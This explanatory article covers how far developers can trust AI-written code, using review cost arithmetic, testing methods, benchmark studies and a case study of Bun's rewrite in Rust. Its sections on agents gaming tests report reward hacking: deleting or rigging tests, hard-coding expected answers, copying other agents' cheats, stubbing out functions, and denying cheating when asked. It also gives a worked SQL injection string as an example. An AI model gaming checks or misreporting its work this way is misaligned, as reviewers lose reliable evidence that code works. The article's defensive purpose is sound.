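# When Developers Should Trust AI-Generated Code

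## What it means to trust code, and when a check is worth its cost

AI-generated code is code that an AI system substantially produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Early tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested a line or a function while a programmer typed. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can read a codebase (a program's source files), edit files, run commands and propose finished changes with limited human direction. With either kind of tool, someone has to decide whether a change is safe to put into use.

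A developer who accepts AI-generated code too readily releases faulty software to users, and one who accepts too little of it spends hours redoing work that was already right. Checks take time and none of them finds every fault, so developers can't avoid both problems by checking everything as thoroughly as possible. They have to decide how much checking each change deserves.

### From prompt to production

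Suppose a developer wants an online shop to try again when the payment company's servers fail to respond. With an assistant, the developer types a prompt (an instruction in ordinary language), gets back code and adds it piece by piece, usually reading at least a little of it along the way. An agent given the same prompt does the task alone. It searches the codebase for the payment code, edits several files, runs the program, reads the error messages and edits again. It normally makes these changes on a branch, a separate version of the code, so the shared version stays untouched.

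The result goes into a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), a set of proposed code changes that the developer or the agent submits for review. Opening one usually starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program and runs automated tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the actual output with the expected output. Many teams also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, and run static analysis, which searches code for faults without running it. GitHub advises teams to finish all of this before a developer starts reviewing. The reviewer then reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Merging adds the change to the shared codebase, and deployment puts it into live use, which programmers call production. A check that a change must pass on the way to production is called a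 gate.

Passing tests can miss a serious fault. IET's *when the green check proves the wrong thing*, an article from the British engineering institution, describes a small pull request that changes how a program retries calls to a payment provider. The code is readable, CI has passed, and a few tests simulate one failed call followed by a successful one. None of this shows what happens when the first payment goes through and only the confirmation is lost, in which case a retry may charge the customer twice. An agent can write the tests and the summary as well as the code, so the evidence for a change may come from the same source as the change itself.

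Plenty of code never goes through this process. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by scientists who program, each about one task they had given to an AI tool. Just over half (52.8%) described running the code to see whether it worked. Automated tests came up in 3% of the accounts and review by another person in 2%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the analysis counted only what people thought to write down, but these scientists relied mostly on their own judgement to decide whether to accept the code.

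### Trust and reliance

Research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. Reliance therefore doesn't always match trust. A tired reviewer with forty pull requests waiting may merge code without trusting it much, while a colleague who trusts an agent completely may still read every line because company policy requires it.

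Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

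For code, over-reliance means accepting wrong output because an automated system produced or endorsed it; many researchers call this automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing sound output because an automated system produced it. Parasuraman and Riley trace such disuse largely to false alarms, as when a programmer mutes a noisy code scanner. They also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, and people's roles become by-products of the automation. A firm that has agents write its code and leaves its engineers to read all the output, however fast it arrives, fits this description fairly well.

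The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on code only as much as its reliability warrants. Matching an agent's average reliability is not enough. If an agent's changes are sound nine times in ten and a reviewer accepts nine in ten of them at random, then out of a hundred changes the reviewer will on average approve nine of the ten faulty ones and reject nine of the ninety sound ones. This reviewer lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the ability to tell different levels of capability apart. They also use the term specificity for attaching trust to a particular function at a particular time. An agent may be dependable at adding a form to a web page but poor at writing code that handles simultaneous requests, and a new version of the underlying model may change both.

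### What reviewers know about authors

Reviewers have always relied on what they know about the person who wrote a change to judge whether it is good. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. Of these practitioners, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust in human work, compared with 15.5% for AI work.

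| What respondents go by | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | not asked |
| Author's experience | 59.6% | not asked |
| Familiarity with that part of the system | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Asking for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Expertise of the person who prompted the AI | not asked | 57.5% |
| Reputation of the AI tool | not asked | 32.3% |

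Two of these drops may come partly from the wording of the questions, because for AI-authored changes, the questions about familiarity and clarification referred to the person who had prompted the AI. The figures are also self-reported. Still, respondents picked fewer cues on average for AI work (3.76 against 4.33), and when they looked for a substitute for the author, they turned to the human prompter far more often than to the maker of the tool.

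The weakness of track record is the least obvious, because a coding agent does have a record of a sort. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, compares agents with another team inside a large company. If that team gives him an image-resizing service, he reads the documentation, tries the service and looks at its code only if something breaks. He has begun to treat Claude Code the same way for routine work, because it keeps getting that work right. But the other team has a professional reputation to protect and can answer for its mistakes, and it bothers him that Claude Code has no such reputation. He also worries that each unreviewed change that turns out well strengthens the habit of skipping review, which may persist when the model gets a task it handles badly.

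Lee and See say that trust can rest on performance (what a system has done), process (how it works) or purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A reviewer often has little evidence about an agent besides its performance.

The second gap is familiarity with the system. For ezyang (2025), a software engineer and blogger, the ideal is to work with long-time senior teammates whose small decisions need no inspection. Language models, by contrast, had no memory as of December 2025, in ezyang's judgement, and had to rediscover the whole system on every run. Teams can narrow the gap with instruction files that an agent reads at the start of each session. Discourse's *ai can code but it doesnt care about quality* (2026) recommends such files for maintaining a project's standards, but notes that an AI tool faces no consequences for its mistakes.

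A developer can ask an agent about the code and will get a fluent answer, but that answer is also generated, and it may come from a session with no record of why the original session chose one approach over another. As one of the survey's respondents put it, "there's no author intent to appeal to". The person who wrote the prompt can say what the change was for, but may not understand how it works.

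Older evidence suggests that people treat delegating to a machine differently from delegating to a person. In an experiment that Lee and See recount, participants running a pasteurization plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Their decision to delegate was more closely tied to trust when they thought they were dealing with a machine. The experimenters suggested that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine. A reviewer of agent-written code is in much the same position as someone delegating to a machine, unless somebody else has agreed to own the change.

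Outward signs of care have also become less reliable. Willison used to take a repository with a hundred commits (saved steps in its history), a good introduction and thorough tests as evidence that its author had taken trouble. He can now produce one in half an hour, and he says he cannot tell by looking whether it is as good as one made with care, even when the project is his own. He now gives more weight to evidence of use, such as someone having run the tool every day for two weeks, than to a tidy repository.

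### Probability, impact and detectability

If the code's author offers so little to go on, developers have to judge the change itself and its setting. *I still care about the code* (2025), a post in a Thoughtworks series on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives three factors for deciding how closely to look. It first contrasts large language models, the kind of AI behind coding tools, with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Programmers do not inspect a compiler's output, because the same input predictably yields the same result. A large language model infers a likely output instead, so some chance of error always remains, however good the model and the instructions are.

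The first factor is the impact of a mistake. It is higher if the mistake will wake someone at night, or if the software is critical to the business rather than a side tool. To judge impact, the post suggests imagining that you are on call for the application and asking at what point you would be willing to deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. The second factor is the probability of a mistake, which depends on the AI setup, the difficulty of the problem and whether the model has the context it needs. The third is detectability, the chance that reviews or other safeguards will catch the mistake.

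"To vibe or not to vibe", a companion post on the same site, gives more detail on the three factors: probability of error, impact and detectability. Programmer DD retells it in *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*. Errors are more likely when the programming language is rare in the training data, the tool searches the codebase poorly, or the codebase is tangled. Developers who know the code can detect problems more easily. When probability and impact are low and detectability is high, a developer can skip review if the program works. In the opposite case, the code needs intensive review and a fallback. An example between these extremes is a migration project whose team used AI to write specifications of an old system. The team rated probability medium because the model often struggled with instructions and lacked access to the backend code. It also rated impact medium, since thousands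 of outside partners depended on the system, and detectability medium, since there was no test suite to check the results against. The team therefore ran its prompts several times and compared the output with the decompiled program. It also planned to bring in domain experts and build tests to check whether the old and new systems behaved alike.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* argues that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its blast radius, or how much damage a failure would cause. This is slightly overstated, since a trivial edit to a critical system may need only a glance. But differences in impact will often outweigh the other two factors, because losses range from a few dollars to millions while probabilities can't exceed one.

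The same reasoning explains where vibe coding makes sense. *Vibe Coding* (2026), also on Fowler's site, defines it as building software by prompting a model and trying out the result without ever looking at the code. The article finds it best suited to disposable software for a limited audience. Willison accepts vibe coding for personal tools, where a bug harms the maker, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software meant for other people because it puts their information at risk.

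### A rule for when to check

Ordinary expected-value arithmetic turns these factors into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious defect, *d* the chance that a particular check finds the defect if it is there, *L* the loss if the defect gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the defect slips past only with chance 1 − *d*, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and the team pays *c* as well. The check leaves the team better off when the loss it prevents is larger than its cost:

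*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Two invented cases illustrate the rule. In both, a change has a one-in-ten chance of a serious defect (*p* = 0.1), a review would find that defect half the time (*d* = 0.5), and the review costs $150 of an engineer's time. If the change affects billing and a missed defect would cost $10,000, the review prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $500 of expected loss, so the team should do it. If the change is to an internal script whose failure would cost $200, the review costs fifteen times the $10 of expected loss it prevents, so the team should skip it. If the script later breaks, that alone does not show over-reliance. With these probabilities, the review breaks even when a missed defect would cost $3,000.

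In the posts on Fowler's site, high detectability is a reason to review less, but in the formula, a high *d* makes a check more attractive. These are consistent if *p* is the chance that a defect is still present after the checks already done. If the $10,000 change first passes a test suite that would have exposed four in five such defects, the chance that one remains drops from 10% to about 2.2%. The same review then prevents about $109 of expected loss, which is less than the review costs. This assumes that the reviewer still catches half of whatever the tests missed. Readers may well miss the same defects that tests do, in which case the review is worth even less.

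The rule also applies to each possible check separately. This helps developers avoid treating review as all or nothing, a mistake ezyang (2026) describes in which people who lack time to read every line don't look at the code at all. If a change could cause a $2,000 loss, a full review that costs $150 and prevents $100 of expected loss isn't worth doing. A quick look at the riskiest function might cost $25 and find a fifth of the defects, which would prevent $40 of expected loss and make the check worthwhile.

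Developers can also make *L* smaller. For tlparse, a developer tool, ezyang proposes separating experimental features from the stable ones that users see by default, and making it easy to return to an older version after a bad update. Measures like these take work to set up once, then lower the stakes of every later change.

### Where the rule is weak

The formula looks more exact than its inputs are. Nobody knows *p* for a single change. In the $10,000 case, the review is worth its cost if *p* is above 3%, so two engineers who guess 1% and 10% will reach opposite decisions, though both guesses may sound reasonable. A large company can estimate *p* from its history of failures, as Meta does when it scores changes for risk, but a small team with a new model has little history. *L* is just as uncertain, and it has to include losses to customers and strangers, which the person deciding may be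 tempted to leave out. The cost *c* should include time wasted on false alarms.

Rare, very large losses are a bigger problem than ordinary guesswork. Suppose the billing change also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that would cost $5 million. That adds $5,000 of expected loss, five times as much as the common defect, and the decision then depends on a probability that no one can measure. A team that merged 500 such changes would have about a 61% chance of never seeing the fault, and would probably conclude that its light checking was fine, which is Willison's worry about repeated success. An average is also the wrong measure for a loss that would close the business, because the firm would not survive to see the good years that were supposed to balance it. For changes that could do damage on that scale, a fixed requirement to check is safer than a fresh calculation each time.

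The value of *d* is easy to overlook because people who have just run a check usually feel that it worked. O'Brien and colleagues compared scientists' confidence in their evaluation of AI output with the methods they described and found no reliable association. Confidence was associated with how much the scientists trusted the tool and themselves. The payment example shows how wrong that feeling can be. Tests that try one failed call and then one successful call may be quite good at catching a missing retry, but their *d* for a double charge is close to zero.

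## What passing tests shows, and what edge cases add

When a test passes, one version of a program has run on one input in one environment, and the test oracle has accepted the output. The oracle is the standard used to judge whether the output is right. It is usually an expected value written into the test, but it can also be an older working version of the program or a person's judgement. Anything more that a developer concludes from a passing test is an inference.

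Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examine how far passing tests can show that code is correct. This depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected outputs are right, and where the tests ran. They call a patch (a change to existing code, usually to fix a fault) plausible when it passes a particular set of tests. It is correct only if it does what the requirements demand on all the inputs the program is meant to handle.

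Such patches were a problem long before language models. Earlier repair programs searched through many candidate edits for one that passed the tests. Wu and colleagues recount Long and Rinard's finding that wrong candidates that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Another group found that novice programmers also wrote patches that fitted the tests too narrowly.

A reproduction test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which shows that the change affected the reported fault. A regression test checks that what worked before still works. If every test in a bug-fix pull request would also have passed on the old code, the tests give no evidence that the bug is gone.

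### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share *q* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same mix. Each input passes with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a run with no failures, the usual convention is to rule out any value of *q* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

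(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*. The equation then becomes *nq* ≈ 3, or

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs 300 random tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 1% of inputs.

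Passing 300 random tests is a weak guarantee for most software. If 1 input in 10,000 triggers a fault, the chance that all 300 tests miss it is 0.9999<sup>300</sup>, or about 97%. A tester would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. A service that handles a million requests a day would trigger it about 100 times daily.

The rule also holds only if nobody selected the code because it passed these same tests, and coding agents routinely violate that condition. An agent runs the tests and edits the code until they pass. Suppose it makes 20 attempts, each wrong on a different 1% of inputs. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63%. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the tests an agent can use while it works from those a team holds back until the agent has finished,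 and only the held-back tests approximate a fresh sample.

Developers rarely draw test inputs at random, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to an ordinary test suite. Three hundred near-identical tests may show less than 300 random ones, and half a dozen well-chosen inputs can expose a fault that thousands of random inputs would miss.

### Finding an edge case in one short function

An edge case is an unusual but possible input or state, such as an empty list or two simultaneous requests. Suppose a shop sends customer records to a mailing service that accepts at most 10,000 records per batch and returns an error if a batch is empty. A developer asks an agent for a function that works out how many batches to send, and the agent writes this in Python:

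```python
def batch_count(n, size):
    return n // size + 1
```

The `//` sign divides and drops the remainder. For 25,000 records, the division gives 2 full batches, and the function adds one more for the 5,000 left over. The agent also writes two tests, which check that 4,000 records need 1 batch and 25,000 need 3. Both pass, and coverage is 100% because the function's only line ran.

But 20,000 records fill exactly two batches, and the function returns 3. The third batch is empty, so the mailing service returns an error. If the number of records varied evenly over a wide range, this would happen 1 time in 10,000, and 300 random tests would miss it 97% of the time. In practice it could happen much more often, because exports tend to stop at round numbers and some nights may have no records.

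**Boundary values** are inputs at, just below and just above each point where the program's behaviour should change. The batch limit supplies the obvious ones here:

| Records | Batches needed | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 (wrong) |
| 10,001 | 2 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 3 (wrong) |

Three of the six tests find the fault. Edge-case testing works here because the requirement states the limit. It helps less when the code has a limit that nobody mentioned, such as the largest number a database column can store.

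**Property-based testing** replaces individual expected values with a statement that must hold for every valid input. Here, if the function returns *b* batches, they must have room for all *n* records (*b* × *size* ≥ *n*), and one batch fewer must be too few ((*b* − 1) × *size* < *n*). A library such as Hypothesis generates inputs, checks the statement on each, and simplifies any failing input so that a person can understand it.

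With the batch size fixed at 10,000, a hundred purely random record counts would have only about a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If the tester also varies the batch size between 1 and 20, it divides the record count exactly in about 18% of cases, and a hundred cases are almost certain to expose the fault. The choice of property matters just as much, because checking only that the answer is never negative would have missed the fault.

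**Mutation testing** checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the test suite on each one. If a test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. If every test passes, there may be behaviour that the tests don't check. With the agent's two original tests, changing `+ 1` to `- 1` causes a failure because the function returns 1 for 25,000 records instead of 3. Both tests still pass if the tool changes `n` to `n - 1`.

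The developer then looks for an input on which the original and the surviving mutant differ, and finds that they differ on 20,000. The original returns 3 and the mutant returns 2, so the developer has to decide which is right. In this case the mutant is correct. More often the original is right, and the developer adds a test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so the time spent on them is wasted.

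### What stronger tests found in agents' patches

Coding benchmarks let researchers measure how often wrong code passes weak tests, because many agents attempt the same tasks and anyone can retest their patches. An early example, EvalPlus (Liu et al., 2023), added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed that the original tests missed some wrong code.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to professional work. Its 500 tasks come from the history of open-source Python projects. An agent gets the codebase and a description of an issue, and its patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests, including those added with the developers' own fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) strengthened those tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote extra tests, including some for lines related to the fix that no test had run. It then wrote altered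 versions of the developers' fix that were wrong but still passed the tests. AI reviewers voted on which versions were really wrong, and the model wrote more tests to catch those.

The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

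Higher coverage accounted for little of this. The first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Aiming tests at unexecuted lines raised that to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. A team that asks an agent to increase coverage may therefore gain little evidence that its code is correct, because the new tests may run more lines without checking much about what those lines produce.

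One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a test that used a number as the password. It is debatable whether Django must handle an all-digit password entered as a number, but someone could easily type one into a settings file.

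Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but overlooked others. Boundary violations and off-by-one errors, the kind of mistake in `batch_count`, accounted for only 7. Boundary tests take little effort and are worth writing, but catching most of these failures would have required someone to think about what the change was supposed to do.

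Stronger tests can also reject good code. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the added tests required a detail of the developers' solution that a correct alternative might not share. They corrected those tests before reporting the main result. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total, so the finding doesn't depend on the corrections. However, the figure describes benchmark patches, and a company's own rate could be much higher or lower. The method also starts from a known correct fix, which a team building a new feature doesn't have, but the team can still mutate the agent's code, as in the example above, and judge the surviving mutants itself.

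OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found two kinds of faulty tests in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Some tests failed working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others let incomplete fixes through because they checked too little of the requested feature. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag suspicious tasks, then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while a separate review by five software engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It had earlier recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found serious flaws, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

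The tests in both benchmarks came from real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change and could ask each other about anything unclear. Most companies' tests are written the same way. Such a test can fail even when the change is sound, so a failure is a reason to check the test as well as the code before discarding the change.

### Test results and maintainers' decisions

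A project may still reject correct code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. To allow for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

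Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could in principle catch. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The 24-point gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much wrong code the tests let through, and the study's automated score is a poor guide to how much work remains after the tests pass.

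The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had a single attempt, without the chance human contributors normally get to respond to comments. Models have improved quickly since mid-2024. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But that score also comes from automated tests, and many of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so it doesn't show whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed. METR's figure is therefore a reason for caution about the agents of late 2026, but not a good estimate for them.

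### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Agents usually write tests along with the code. These tests help catch slips, such as a misspelt variable or a case the agent meant to handle but forgot. They are much less useful for catching misunderstandings because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a new test can cover more behaviour and still be based on the same misreading of the issue as the broken patch.

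This can happen in two ways with `batch_count`. The agent may reason that there is always a last, partly filled batch, and write a test that expects 3 batches for 20,000 records. Or it may run the function, get 3, and copy that into the test as the expected value. Either way, the test passes even though the function is wrong. A developer who later corrects the function will see the test fail and may undo the correction.

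Mistakes shared by an agent's code and tests can change whether a review is worth its cost. In the earlier $10,000 example, the tests cut the chance of a serious defect from 10% to 2.2%, too low to justify a $150 review. Suppose instead that half of the agent's defects come from misreading the task, and that its own tests catch none of these. The tests then catch only two in five defects, and the chance that one remains is 6.3%. The same review now prevents about $310 of expected loss, so it is worth doing. The one-half figure is hypothetical because nobody seems to have measured how often an agent's code and tests share a mistake, but even a fairly modest overlap is enough to justify the review.

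The remedy is to get the expected answers from somewhere else. For `batch_count`, the developer could write down the six answers in the boundary table before the agent starts, which takes a couple of minutes. A team could also take expected outputs from a written specification or an older version of the program. Asking a fresh session to write tests from the requirement, without showing it the code, prevents it from copying the code's outputs. But the same model may still interpret an ambiguous requirement the same way in both the code and the tests. A different model might interpret it differently, though two models can also make the same mistake.

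### When an agent games the tests

An agent can also make tests pass without solving the problem. It might delete a failing test, loosen the expected value, or write code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. In `batch_count`, a line that returns 2 for 20,000 records would pass a test of that input but leave the results for 10,000 and 30,000 wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

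In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how often AI agents cheated on programming tasks that had one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code that failed this test, report that the test was faulty, or cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything.

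Vaid traced this difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Developers often write similar instructions ("keep going until the tests are green"), so it makes sense to also say what the agent should do if a test looks wrong.

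Seeing another agent cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, where nearly all were labeled "rejected". This suggests that teams should remove rejected cheats from whatever later agents read, and probably also start a new session. On a second problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

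These rates come from tasks in which passing every test required cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. An ordinary task with sound tests gives an agent less reason to cheat. Behavior also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

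The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers a broader comparison of how often agents cheat. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with tests, such as when an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. The figures are therefore a rough guide to which models need closer watching, but they don't measure the chance that a given pull request contains a rigged test.

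Reports from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody verified the complaints, and users can only report tampering that they notice. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't dependable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

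If agents open hundreds of pull requests a week, even a cheating rate of 1% means a few that cheat every week. Most test tampering takes little work to prevent. The gate should run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, compare the number of tests that ran with the number that ran before the change, and send any pull request that alters, skips or deletes an existing test to a person. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the program that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on the programming language PHP in which the patched PHP interpreter was used to help judge its own test results.

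Even when test files are locked, an agent can read them and write code for the particular inputs they contain. For important changes, the team can hide some tests from the agent and run them at the end. These tests gradually lose their value if the agent sees the result each time and tries again, because it is then searching for code that passes them too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) includes coding tasks with planted shortcuts, and software can detect when an agent takes them. A team could use similar traps to compare agents before choosing one, without relying on a person or another AI system to spot each cheat.

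### The Bun rewrite

The tests that deserve the most trust existed before the agent began and describe behaviour that people already depend on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that such tests made possible. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Up to 64 Claude agents at a time, supervised by one person, rewrote the old version's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed about a year.

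Bun's developers had written its test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Their expected results came from the existing product and predated the new code, so the agents writing in Rust had no part in deciding what counted as right. When the suite first ran on the team's CI servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted. He also checked by hand that the tests were really running.

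The test suite helped check whether a million lines of new code behaved like the old program, which is otherwise very hard to determine. Reviewers could also compare each piece of Rust with the Zig it replaced, because the agents translated file by file. Separate AI reviewers searched every change for faults, and Sumner read much of the code himself. His account doesn't include a comparison showing how the project would have gone with the tests alone. He also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, though the code and its test results are public.

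Agents took shortcuts here too. When Sumner told them to get all the parts to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Code with stand-ins can compile, but tests that run those functions will generally fail. He changed the AI reviewers' instructions so that they rejected such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

One test failed because the Rust version of Bun was better than the old one. The test required an error when Bun read a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version ran out of the memory set aside for that work. The Rust version used less of this memory and could read the file. A developer who assumed every failing test meant bad code would have made the program worse to make this one pass.

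Even with 1.39 million checks, 19 known regressions got through, though the team has since fixed them all. Several were edge cases. Reading a certain kind of text file crashed Bun if the file had an odd number of bytes. A temporary value that an agent left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Another fault appeared only in the optimised release builds that users run, not in the debug builds that developers use, because the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds.

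Willison points to a similar project at Ladybird, a new web browser, whose developers also used AI to move code to Rust. They began with the JavaScript engine because its parts were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests. Both projects copied existing behaviour. When an agent builds something new, there is no old version to compare it with, so the developer has to supply the expected answers or accept weaker evidence.

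Sumner considered the passing test suite enough to merge the code but not to release it as a numbered version. After the merge, the team set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software and looks for crashes. By July 2026, the fuzzing had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 further pull requests.

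## Security analysis and formal proof

Most tests check a program's intended behavior, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs to make it do something it should never do. An attacker may need only one request to trigger a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion requests, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of security.

Suppose an agent writes this Python function so that a shop's customers can look up their orders:

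```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use. For `ana@example.com` it returns Ana's orders, and a test that checks this passes. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1` into the email box. The quotation mark after the x ends the address early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

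```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the attacker gets every customer's orders. This is called SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the address separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as code:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions pass the test for Ana. An edge-case test might have exposed the first version's flaw by luck, because that version fails on a valid address with an apostrophe, such as `o'brien@example.com`. The corrected version still shows Ana's orders to anyone who types her address, because the function never checks who is asking. Testing unusual addresses would not reveal this other flaw.

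### What security scans find and miss

Many static analysis tools track data flow. They mark anything a user can enter as untrusted, follow it through the code, and warn if it reaches a sensitive operation before something has made it safe. In the first version of `find_orders`, the path from `email` to `query` to `db.execute` is easy to follow.

A scanner recognises only the operations listed in its rules. AWS's *June 2026 change log* (2026) for its code-scanning rules lists a new warning for user input that reaches a particular method for compiling Java code. A program with that flaw could have passed the scan a month earlier. Scanners also raise false alarms when they don't recognise the code that makes an input safe. A scanner is unlikely to detect the missing access check in `find_orders`, because the code doesn't specify who may see which orders.

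Dynamic security tests attack the running program. A tester could send the attacker's string to the order page and see whether it returns other customers' orders. A tester who knows the shop's rules could also log in as one customer and request another's orders, which would expose the missing check.

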